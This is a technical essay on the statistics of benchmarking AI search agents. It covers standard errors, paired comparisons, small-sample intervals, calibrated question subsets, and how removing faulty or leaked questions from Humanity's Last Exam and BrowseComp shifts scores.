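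Mustahsan and colleagues call single-run results for GPT-4o on Level 3 "essentially unreliable" because 70% of the variance there comes from the attempts. But that share is high, and the ICC low, because GPT-4o almost always fails, so its solve rate varies little between questions. Its attempt variance on Level 3 is the smallest in the table. In a single run on the 26 questions, random variation between attempts adds a standard error of 4.1 points to GPT-4o's score and 6.0 points to GPT-5's.

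They also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises with it. This rule would reject some real improvements. Suppose an agent always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% with an ICC of 1. If a new version still always solves the first half and solves each of the other questions half the time, its score rises to 75% but its ICC falls to 0.33. Whether to trust a gain depends on its standard error, which can't be calculated from the ICC alone.

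An ICC estimated from only a few attempts per question also tends to be too high. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula would produce most of this fall on its own, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. The formula uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the between-question variance, but with T attempts per question, that variance also includes σ_w²/T from chance variation between attempts. For GPT-5 on Level 1, this alone would raise the ICC from 0.774 with 64 attempts to about 0.80 with two, close to the 0.797 they measured.

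### Counting 3,200 attempts as 3,200 questions

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend estimating the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/(nT)), where p is accuracy, n is the number of questions and T is the number of attempts at each question. This formula treats every attempt as independent, as if 64 attempts at one question gave as much information as one attempt at each of 64 questions. That contradicts their own breakdown of the variance, in which extra attempts don't reduce the part that comes from differences between questions.

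They also ran seven models on a random sample of 50 GAIA questions, again with 64 attempts per question, and GPT-5 with search scored 59.4%. The simple formula gives a margin of ±1.7 points for those 3,200 attempts, but their published interval runs from 47.3% to 71.6%, or ±12.2 points, so they evidently used the between-question variance for their tables.

The simple formula also doesn't work if the goal is only to estimate GPT-5's average score on those same 50 questions. The margin should then be only ±0.9 points, because the choice of questions no longer adds error.

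Miller also warns that several answers to one question aren't independent draws, and advises testers to average the scores for each question first, then compute the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole questions with all their attempts for the same reason.

One of the published intervals still looks too narrow. Mustahsan and colleagues give an interval of 52.9% to 71.7% for GPT-5 on Level 1, but the between-question variance in their table, with 53 questions, implies roughly 50% to 74%. Their other GAIA intervals match the variances they report.

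### A sample of 50 against the full 165

In their tests, GPT-5 scored 59.4% on the random sample of 50 questions and 55.2% on all 165, which shows that a random sample can shift a score by 4.2 points.

This miss is ordinary luck. GPT-5's score on a random 50 of the 165 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, even after correcting for the finite set, so about four in ten such samples would miss by at least as much as this one did. Running each question 64 times couldn't prevent the miss, because the repeats only gave a more precise score on those 50 questions.

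GPT-4o scored 21.6% on the same 50 questions and 20.4% on the full set, a difference of only 1.2 points. A sample can therefore raise one agent's score more than another's, so a tester can't remove the error by subtracting the same number of points from every score. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o was 34.8 points on the full set and 37.9 on the sample. This 3-point change in the lead was smaller than the 4-point change in GPT-5's own score because GPT-4o also scored higher on the sample.

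### Comparing two agents on the same questions

Running both agents on the same sample makes the comparison between them more precise. If the sample contains unusually easy questions, both scores rise, and much of that increase cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Miller shows that this lowers the variance of the difference by 2Cov(x₁, x₂)/n, where the covariance measures how much the same questions tend to be easy for both agents. He calls this a "free" reduction in error because it requires no extra attempts.

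A paired comparison needs each agent's result on every question. Suppose two agents answer the same 165 questions and get 100 and 88 right. From the totals alone, the difference is 7.3 points with a margin of ±10.7, so it could easily be luck.

Now suppose the two agents disagreed on only 30 questions, with the first right on 21 of them and the second on 9. The questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, the 30 disagreements should split like coin flips, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would happen only 4% of the time. If they had disagreed on 60 questions with the same total scores, the split would have been 36 to 24, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 16% of the time.

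This method is McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing agents. It gives a p-value, the probability that two equally good agents would differ by at least as much as the measured gap. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. For more than two agents, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several averages over the same items differ. With two agents, it gives the same result as a paired test.

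Pairing doesn't make every small gap statistically significant. In the best case for Kimi K3, it answered every question that Claude Opus 5 did, plus five more. A split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 6%, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Each agent probably solved dozens of questions that the other missed, which would make a lead of five even less convincing.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. One of his examples is HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, almost the same number as GAIA's validation set. For models that score around 50%, these are the smallest differences that would count as significant:

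| Method | One attempt per question | Averaged over many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging helps paired comparisons so much because similar models do badly on the same questions. Pairing therefore removes most of the between-question variance, and what remains is mainly luck in the attempts, which averaging reduces. For a fixed number of attempts, adding questions is still at least as good as repeating them. Wang's result matters for teams that have already run every question and can afford to run them again. It may apply less to search agents with very different tools, which are more likely to do badly on different questions.

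Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the total scores. With one attempt per question, the paired difference between two models usually has about the same standard error as a single model's score. For two versions of an agent that each score around 37% on the same 130 questions, that standard error is about 4 points, so a difference needs to reach about 8 points to be significant.

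Few of the differences that teams discuss are that large. Xie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the last stage of QUEST's training, slightly lowered its scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, and they suggest that it weakened the model's general reasoning. But they tested on only 130 exam questions and 103 GAIA questions, so the drop may be due to chance. They also found that much smaller versions of QUEST did nearly as well on most benchmarks, but samples of this size could hide a real loss of five points.

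Kapoor and colleagues report that giving models more reasoning effort led to equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, we would expect that result in at least half of the comparisons by chance, so 21 is unsurprising. The count could also arise if effort helped a little, because single runs on benchmarks with as few as 45 questions would often miss a small gain.

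### Small samples and scores near zero

The margins so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats the possible scores as a symmetrical bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well the approximation works. They chose true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests at each accuracy and sample size, and checked how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples.

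The approximation fails most clearly near 0% and 100%. If an agent gets every question wrong, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent could never succeed.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score. It includes every true accuracy p for which the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at p instead of at the measured score. With z = 1.96 and a measured score of s, it runs between

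(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For many published scores, the normal approximation and Wilson's formula give similar intervals. Yunque DeepResearch's 81 correct answers out of 103 on GAIA give 70.7% to 86.6% with the normal approximation and 69.8% to 85.4% with Wilson's formula. The two differ more for WebThinker's 2 correct answers out of 12 on Level 3, where the normal approximation gives an impossible lower end of −4% and Wilson's formula gives 5% to 45%.

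Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for benchmarks with thousands. Search-agent teams mostly use smaller samples, and the better formula is just as easy to compute.

### BrowseComp-Small: none out of 60 against six

Even a very small sample can reveal a difference between agents. On the 60 test questions in BrowseComp-Small, an open agent called ODR got none right, as did the research agents of Anthropic and Google. An improved version of ODR, called ODR+, got six right.

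ODR answered none of the 60 BrowseComp questions correctly, but its true accuracy could still be as high as about 5%. A system with accuracy p would miss all 60 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives approximately the same limit. For ODR+, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 20%.

These two ranges barely overlap, but comparing the agents directly is a better test. McNemar's test normally needs the results for each question, but here the totals are enough. ODR got nothing right, so the agents disagreed only on the six questions ODR+ answered correctly. If the agents were equally good, all six disagreements would favor the same agent with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives 2.7%. ODR+ is therefore probably better than ODR, though the test gives little indication of how much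 better.

The case is weaker if each of the three systems that scored zero counts as a separate comparison, because more comparisons make it more likely that one will look significant by chance. *evalci* corrects for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, raising 3.1% to 9.4%. Anthropic's and Google's agents also often wrote long reports instead of the short answers that the benchmark requires, which is another explanation for their zeros and a problem that more questions wouldn't fix.

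ODR+ answered 12 of the 60 development questions correctly (20%), twice its score on the test questions. Its developers had tuned it on the development questions, and they mention overfitting, which means fitting the agent too closely to those questions, as a possible reason for the gap. But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 20%, so luck could also explain it. They would have needed about 200 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 20% to 10%.

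The smallest sample in the paper is 20 questions. The team drew them at random from the 60 test questions to find out which parts of ODR+ mattered. The full agent got five right. It got one right without its step for splitting up questions, one without its planning, and none without its structured final answer. The team concludes that all three parts are critical.

Even if the weakened agents solved nothing that the full agent missed, which would give the lowest possible p-values, those values are 12.5% for a drop from five correct answers to one and 6.3% for a drop from five to none. All three drops point the same way, but they depend on the same five correct answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

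Those five correct answers look lucky, because ODR+ got six of the 60 test questions right, and a random 20 should include about two of them. If the team reused the original run, the chance of drawing five or more of those six was only 1.3%. An agent that solves 10% of the questions on average gets none or one right out of 20 about 39% of the time, so the weakened versions may have been no worse than the full agent.

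## Can a subset be chosen to reproduce the full result?

Instead of drawing a random sample, a team that has already run several agents on every question can choose a calibrated subset, on which those agents scored about the same as on the full set. It can then run new agents only on that subset. This saves a lot of money, but it is useful only if agents built after the team chose the subset also score about the same on it as they would on the full set.

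### BrowseComp-Lite-185

Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*, a paper on a search agent from Peking University and ByteDance, built such a subset because they couldn't afford to run every version of their model on all of BrowseComp. They worked as follows:

1. They put the 1,266 questions in a random order once and kept that order.
2. They treated the first K questions as a candidate subset, for many values of K.
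3. They took earlier full runs by several models and training checkpoints, and compared each run's score on the first K questions with its score on all 1,266.
4. For each tolerance from 1 to 5 points, they looked for the smallest K at which the earlier runs stayed within it.
5. They fixed K at 185 and named the subset BrowseComp-Lite-185.

They did this for five runs with one attempt per question and for four runs scored on the best of five attempts, presumably pass@5. For comparison, the last row of the table shows how large a plain random sample must be to have a 95% chance of landing within each tolerance if the agent scores 60%.

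| Tolerance in points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, five earlier runs | 345 | 230 | 185 | Not given | Not given |
| Best of five attempts, four earlier runs | 785 | 695 | 650 | 190 | 185 |
| Random sample, 95% chance | 1,114 | 818 | 567 | 397 | 286 |

The calibrated subset is a random sample of 185 questions that happened to closely reproduce the full results of five particular runs. The procedure puts the questions in random order and chooses only where to stop, so it never picks a question for being representative. For an agent with 60% accuracy whose results are unrelated to those runs, the score on 185 random questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, or a 95% margin of ±6.5. The subset therefore only appears to need a third as many questions as a random sample for a tolerance of 3 points.

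Looking for the smallest K also favours chance matches. As K grows, the score on the first K questions moves above and below the full score, and the search ends the first time the two are close enough. With a slightly larger K, they could be too far apart again.

A subset that fits single-attempt scores well may not fit best-of-five scores, because the same random order of questions was lucky for the first and unlucky for the second. At 185 questions, the best-of-five error was between 4 and 5 points. Just below 650 questions, at least one of the four runs was still off by more than 3 points, although a random sample of that size has a standard error of at most 1.4 points.

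Ma and colleagues don't report a test on full runs that weren't used to choose K. Their finished agent scored 72.8% on all of BrowseComp and 65.2% on the 185-question subset, but the subset runs left out the step in which the agent checks its answer. The 7.6-point gap therefore doesn't show how closely the subset reproduces the full result.

They mainly use the subset to compare versions of their own agent, which is safer because an error in the overall level largely cancels out in a paired comparison. One training method lowered the score from 60.4% to 51.7%, while their preferred method raised it to 65.2%. The 13.5-point difference between the two methods is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The 4.8-point rise is less certain, since it is about nine questions.

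### Models fail the same questions

Agreement with five earlier runs is worth much less than five separate confirmations if the runs resemble one another. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that models often share an architecture, much of their training data, or even a parent model, so they tend to fail the same questions. A sample with too many of these questions lowers all their scores together.

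Let v be the variance of one agent's error, meaning its score on the sample minus its full score. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which equals the correlation between their results on individual questions. The average error of M agents then has a variance of

(Mv + M(M − 1)ρv) / M² = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With more agents, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. Checking a subset against a hundred similar models therefore can't average away the error they share.

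The same model shows how much a successful calibration says about a new agent. Suppose the subset reproduced the full scores of all M earlier runs exactly, and the new agent has the same correlation ρ with each of them. The covariance between its error and their average error is ρv. Squaring that and dividing by the two variances gives the share of the new agent's variance that the earlier runs account for:

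ρ² / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

For five earlier runs and 185 BrowseComp questions at 60% accuracy, this leaves the following errors:

| Correlation with earlier runs | Remaining standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 points | ±6.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | ±5.0 points |
| 0.75 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points |

A correlation of 0.75 is about what two runs of the same agent would have. The ICC is the correlation between two attempts at the same question, and GPT-5's was near 0.75 on most of GAIA. So even a perfect match with five earlier runs would leave a margin of error of several points for a sixth run of the same agent. The match was only within 3 points, so the margin is wider.

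A test of ordinary language models without tools shows how a new model can depart from the pattern seen in earlier ones. In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) calibrated their subsets more carefully than the Traverse team did. They drew 10,000 random subsets at each size and recorded each subset's largest error across seven models. They then took the 95th percentile of those errors and stopped adding questions once a further increase in size lowered it by less than 1 point. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics questions, slightly more than BrowseComp, they settled on 400 questions.

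Most of their subsets also worked for models they had held back. For four larger or compressed models, scores on the 400 mathematics questions differed from full-set scores by 1.6 points on average. But the 250-question subset of IFEval, a test of following instructions, was far off for one model. The original Phi-4-mini scored 1.8 points higher on the subset than on the full set, while a version compressed to use less memory scored 8.2 points lower (54.2% against 62.4%). Compression had evidently hurt it more on the chosen questions than on the others. A new scaffold could have a similarly uneven effect on a search agent.

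### The best of 128 random draws

Ling and colleagues propose a method called BestRand, which keeps random sampling but throws away the unlucky draws. To choose k questions, a tester does the following:

1. Draw a random pool of 4k questions, or take the whole benchmark if it is smaller than that.
2. Run five existing models, the probes, on the pool and record each one's average score.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of k questions from the pool. For each subset, compute the five probes' scores from the results already recorded.
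4. Keep the subset on which those five scores are closest to the pool averages, measured by the sum of squared differences, and run all new models on it.

The third step needs no further model runs, so trying 128 subsets takes almost no extra compute. The method has two advantages over BrowseComp-Lite-185. It fixes the subset size in advance, and it compares many separate draws instead of following one random order until the subset fits.

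Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on ten agent benchmarks, including OSWorld, where agents operate a computer desktop, and tau-bench, where they handle customer service. The table gives the average distance between the subset score and the full score for models that weren't used as probes.

| Share of questions kept | Random sample | BestRand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.48 points | 4.82 points | 12% |
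| 20% | 3.65 points | 3.14 points | 14% |
| 50% | 1.82 points | 1.56 points | 14% |

BestRand reduces the average error slightly. With 20% of the questions, its average error is about the same as that of a random sample of 25%. Most of the benefit is in avoiding unusually large errors, which were on average half as likely with BestRand as with random sampling and two more elaborate methods.

The size of the benchmark also matters, which the percentages don't show. A fifth of BrowseComp is 253 questions, while a fifth of GAIA's validation set is only 33. For an agent that scores 60%, the score on a random fifth would differ from the full score by an average of about 2.2 points on BrowseComp and 6.1 on GAIA. Reducing the error by 14% would still leave an average of more than 5 points on GAIA.

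BestRand saves attempts only if a team reuses the subset. To choose 185 BrowseComp questions, the team would run five probe agents on a pool of 740, which takes 3,700 attempts. Each later run on the subset saves 1,081 attempts compared with a full run, so the total savings exceed the initial 3,700 attempts at the fourth run. A team that already has full results for five agents can skip those initial attempts.

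More complicated methods did worse in these tests. Two of them, TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench, use earlier models' results to group similar questions and pick a representative of each group. On the agent benchmarks, both had larger errors than random sampling at all three sizes in the table. But they had results from only five models to learn from, and such methods improve when they have hundreds. Search-agent benchmarks rarely have that many full runs with published results for every question.

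### Later runs of the same agent

Conditions for calibration are best when a team tests one agent repeatedly. She and Lin (2026) studied this case at Meta in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, using 574 runs of a data-analysis agent on 519 questions. They chose subsets using the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested them on the 287 runs from the next 24 days. BrowseComp-Lite-185 has not been checked in this way.

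Their fixed subsets cover the whole range of difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty from the earlier runs, sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into k groups of nearly equal size. From each group they kept the question closest to the median difficulty and weighted it by the group's share of the benchmark. These subsets worked best when they combined the weighted score with a statistical model's predictions for the questions left out, although the weighted score alone did about as well.

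| Questions run, out of 519 | Random sample | Fixed subset | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 points | 2.65 points | 1.97 points |
| 200 | 1.79 points | 1.40 points | 1.03 points |

With 200 questions, the fixed subset had an average error 22% lower than a random sample's. The adaptive test's error was lower still. It uses the agent's answers so far to choose each question, favoring questions that give the most information about the agent's abilities. In the simplest version, these are the questions the agent has about an even chance of passing. Strong agents therefore get harder questions than weak ones, and both may pass about half. This makes the raw pass rate a poor guide to the full score, so the tester has to estimate the full score with the statistical model.

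She and Lin nevertheless chose the fixed subsets for everyday use because they are simpler to run. They also found that the subsets worked for five other families of agents without recalibration.

Skipping questions whose outcome rarely changes and copying their old results also saves money, but it was less accurate than running a random sample. Running 69% of the questions and copying the rest gave an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random 67%. A likely reason is that copying an old failure hides any improvement on that question, which is what developers are trying to measure.

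### Keeping only questions of medium difficulty

Many readers mainly want to know which agent is better, and a subset can rank agents correctly even if every score on it is wrong. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the questions that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A question that every agent solves or every agent misses can't separate two agents. The statistical information a pass-or-fail question gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it, and is largest at p = 0.5.

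Scores on such a subset are on a different scale from scores on the full set. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has 40 easy, 82 medium and 43 hard questions:

- Agent A solves 90% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its full score is 49%.
- Agent B solves 95%, 70% and 20%. Its full score is 63%.

On the medium questions alone, B's lead is 20 points instead of 14. The order is right, but the gap is too wide.

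Ndzomga predicts full scores from subset scores with a regression fitted to earlier agents. He then tests how well the subset preserves the ranking of agents and predicts their full scores, using agents that he did not use to choose the questions or fit the regression. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is perfectly preserved, and R², the share of the variation in full scores that the prediction explains. Both are averages over seven or eight agent benchmarks, using whichever selection method worked best on each.

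| Agents held out | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Newer agents, with only older ones used to choose questions | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

When the scaffold changes, a subset predicts the order of agents much better than it predicts their scores. If a new scaffold raises every agent's score by ten points, or doubles the gaps between them, the order stays the same but the old conversion gives the wrong scores. On the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, the converted scores for a new scaffold were less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

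However, a change of scaffold can't fully explain the drop in R², because R² fell furthest when a random fifth of the agents was held out. That may be partly because the sample was small. A fifth of GAIA's 32 agents is six or seven, and R², which compares errors with the spread of scores, is unstable with so few.

On GAIA, the filter cut the validation set from 165 questions to 82 and saved a median of $70 per run. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.956 with one agent held out at a time, 0.926 for a new scaffold and 0.974 for newer agents. Overlap slightly inflates these correlations, as it would for any subset, because the full score includes the same 82 answers.

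Random subsets of GAIA did nearly as well as the filter. With the same number of questions, their rank correlation averaged 0.938 and the filter's was 0.946. Individual random subsets ranged from 0.872 to 0.987. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about three in ten random subsets would beat the filter. The filter's main advantage on GAIA is again that it avoids the risk of drawing a poor subset. It helped more on Online Mind2Web, where it reached 0.921 and random subsets averaged 0.808.

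A high rank correlation can also hide mistakes in the order of agents with similar scores, and developers usually want to compare a new agent with its closest rivals. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, is based on how many pairs of agents are in the right order. With the best method on each benchmark, Ndzomga's lowest average tau was 0.80, which means that 90% of pairs were in the right order. With 32 agents there are 496 pairs, so about 50 would be in the wrong order, mostly pairs with similar scores.

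### What happens near the ceiling

A filter based on earlier agents stops distinguishing newer agents as they approach 100%. Suppose two new agents both solve all 82 medium questions, and of the other 83, one solves 75 and the other 70. Their full scores are 95.2% and 92.1%, but on the subset they tie at 100%. Most of the questions that could separate the two agents were removed because earlier agents rarely solved them.

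Using current agents' results to choose new questions helps only for a while. If these agents average 91% on BrowseComp, their average miss rate is 9%. A question in the 30–70% band has a miss rate of at least 30%, so the band can contain at most 9/30, or 30%, of the questions. It will contain fewer if agents also miss questions outside it, for example because the reference answer is wrong. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, already has too few tasks in the band because it is so hard. Only four of its 65 tasks fall there, and the rank correlation on those four averaged just 0.736.

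Ndzomga recommends widening the band when it holds fewer than 10% of the tasks, and rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in ability. He also suggests occasional full runs, with a new selection if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. For GAIA that threshold is too lenient, because even the worst of his random subsets reached 0.872. A filtered subset could stay in use for a long time while doing worse than an unlucky random half.

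### One close result on WebWalkerQA

Some teams defend a subset by comparing it once with the full set. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their NIS-Agent on WebWalkerQA, a benchmark on finding information in the subpages of websites. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 68.50% on 200 random questions and 69.26% on all 680. The team concludes this "confirms" that 200 random questions give a reliable estimate.

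This result is weak evidence for the sampling method, because one sample can hardly distinguish a good method from a poor one. At this accuracy, the score on a random 200 of the 680 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, and about 22% of such samples would land within 0.76 points of the full score. If the true standard error were 6 points, a result this close would still occur about 10% of the time.

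The check also wasn't needed to establish how reliable random sampling is, because the standard-error formula already gives a 95% margin of about ±5.4 points. Whether that is reliable enough depends on the comparison. On 200 questions, NIS-Agent scored 57.5% with GPT-4o, 59.0% with GPT-4.1 and 75.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The margin is much smaller than the 17.5-point gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but larger than the 1.5-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a difference of only three questions.

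The full run shows that these 200 questions were close to the full set in difficulty for one agent. Since models share errors, the same is probably true for a similar model in the same scaffold. But the run gives no evidence about the 200 BrowseComp questions that Zhang and colleagues drew separately, on which NIS-Agent scored 25.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. As an estimate of the score on all 1,266 questions, that 25.0% has a margin of ±5.5 points.

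### Equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions

Liu and colleagues tested on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using an earlier paper's split balanced across easy, medium and hard. Their DAGent scaffold, running Qwen3-235B, scored 94% on the easy questions, 68% on the medium and 22% on the hard. They report the average, 61.3%.

That average estimates the score on all 830 questions only if a third of them belong to each group. Otherwise the accuracies need reweighting by each group's true share, as with GAIA's levels. The effect can be large, as two invented mixes show:

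- 20% easy, 30% medium, 50% hard: 0.2 × 94 + 0.3 × 68 + 0.5 × 22 = 50.2%
- 40% easy, 40% medium, 20% hard: 0.4 × 94 + 0.4 × 68 + 0.2 × 22 = 69.2%

Running more questions in the same equal proportions wouldn't remove this error. It would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

Reweighting can also change which agent is ahead. With the same model, a scaffold that summarises its context scored 88% on easy questions, 60% on medium and 20% on hard, while one that folds finished sub-tasks out of its context scored 94%, 56% and 14%. The summarising scaffold leads by 56.0% to 54.7% with equal weights, but would trail by 72.8% to 74.6% if the full set were 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. No choice of weights can put a rival ahead of DAGent with this model, because it did at least as well as every rival at each level.

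Equal groups are still reasonable for studying how agents cope with difficulty. A random sample might contain too few hard questions to measure performance on them reliably, while this subset has 50. Readers can estimate the full score if a team publishes the accuracy in each group, as Liu and colleagues do, and the number of questions at each difficulty level in the full set.

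## What happens when faulty or leaked questions are removed?

Removing faulty or leaked questions also creates a subset, chosen by whoever removes them. Removing questions with wrong reference answers raises most scores, because agents rarely got credit for those questions. Removing leaked questions usually lowers scores.

### The audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents in 2025. It then checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the check combined AI analysis with human review. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. It released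 a smaller set of vetted questions as HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

An answer may be right even if a paper contradicts it, because the paper may be mistaken or experts may disagree. The organisers responded in September 2025 by adding their own check to the exam's paper. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at 18% on a health-focused subset. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so the flagging rule may explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

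The text-only exam has 323 questions in chemistry, biology and medicine. At FutureHouse's rate, about 94 of them would have doubtful answers, which is 4.4% of all text-only questions. At the organisers' rate of 18%, about 58 would, or 2.7% of the total. Neither figure counts errors in other subjects.

FutureHouse blames the high error rate on the incentive to write questions that models fail. A correct answer is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps faulty ones. If 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions, or 3,500, had a wrong reference answer and nearly all of these passed the filter, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The human reviewers would then have had a few minutes per question to catch them.

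### Dropping a faulty question or repairing it

At Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions.

1. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution separately. Several AI models also made eight attempts at each question.
2. Alibaba's own experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged.
3. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, with further suggestions from models. Alibaba's experts chose the final wording, which gave 1,143 revised questions.
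4. They labelled the other 689 uncertain.

Many of the revised questions had errors only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73% figure overstates how many questions had errors that could affect scores. The test results give a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, with five attempts per question. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04 = 26% of the text-only exam, or about 560 questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models.

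We can also use this share to estimate what each model would have scored if Zhai and colleagues had dropped these questions instead of repairing them. For GPT-5.2, the estimate is (33.35 − 0.26 × 14.44) / 0.74 = 40%.

| Model | Original exam | Faulty questions dropped (estimate) | Faulty questions repaired | Faulty questions only, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48% | 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
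| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46% | 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 40% | 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 36% | 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 31% | 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 24% | 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

The table omits Qwen3-Max, because the paper gives it exactly the same original scores as Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error.

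Dropping the faulty questions would raise these scores by about 4 to 8 points, and repairing them raised the scores by 8 to 12. The six models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 7 points on the original exam, by about 8 when the faulty questions are dropped, and by 5 when they are repaired.

The repaired questions seem easier than the rest for most of these models. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with about 24% of the others. The exam's original filter may explain this, because it let through easy questions whose reference answers were wrong, and these questions are still easy after their answers are corrected.

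A less reassuring explanation is that the revisers relied on answers suggested by models. Zhai and colleagues say that models only supplied supporting evidence and experts made the decisions. They also point out that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better after the repairs. But this would also happen if the experts had adopted answers that models gave with high confidence, so it doesn't rule that explanation out. A stronger test would have new experts answer the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

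Some repairs are also open to dispute. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The task is to give the share of tokens the second model should accept if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the two. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. The question's writer evidently had real hardware in mind, so an expert could defend either answer.

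Zhai and colleagues seem to have kept the 689 uncertain questions in their full-set scores. A team that also drops these questions will change the mix of subjects, because the revisers repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. When engineering and humanities questions failed the first check, the experts left most of them as uncertain. Search probably helps more with humanities questions than with mathematics, so a search agent could gain less from its tools on the cleaned exam.

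### From 1,266 BrowseComp questions to 830

Chen and colleagues left a third of BrowseComp's questions out of BrowseComp-Plus, mostly because evidence was missing rather than because the questions were wrong.

| Reason for dropping questions | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| o3 gave no usable evidence, through formatting errors or low confidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one page that o3 cited was impossible to download, or didn't exist | 137 | 1,005 |
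| The question failed the human check | 175 | 830 |

The human check removed 42 questions that require distances from Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous or multiple answers. One of those 13 asks for the username of a story's author on an internet forum, but the story credits three usernames and the reference answer gives only one. Most of the other questions failed because the annotators couldn't find enough evidence, even though they were told to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

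Chen and colleagues also found outright errors, though they don't say how many. One question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are two people with the same name.

The 830 remaining questions are probably somewhat easier than the original set. O3 was given the answer when it looked for evidence, so a question on which it still lacked confidence is likely to be hard for an agent that doesn't know the answer. Dropping questions with wrong answers also raises scores. But a formatting error or a page that blocks downloads has little to do with difficulty. The first two cuts removed questions for both kinds of reason, and Chen and colleagues don't separate them.

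The dropped questions make up 34% of BrowseComp, so an agent's score on the remaining 830 questions exceeds its full score by 0.34 times the difference between its accuracy on the kept and the dropped questions. If its accuracy is 10 points higher on the kept questions, its score rises by 3.4 points. Any team that has saved its results from a full BrowseComp run could measure this difference without running the agent again.

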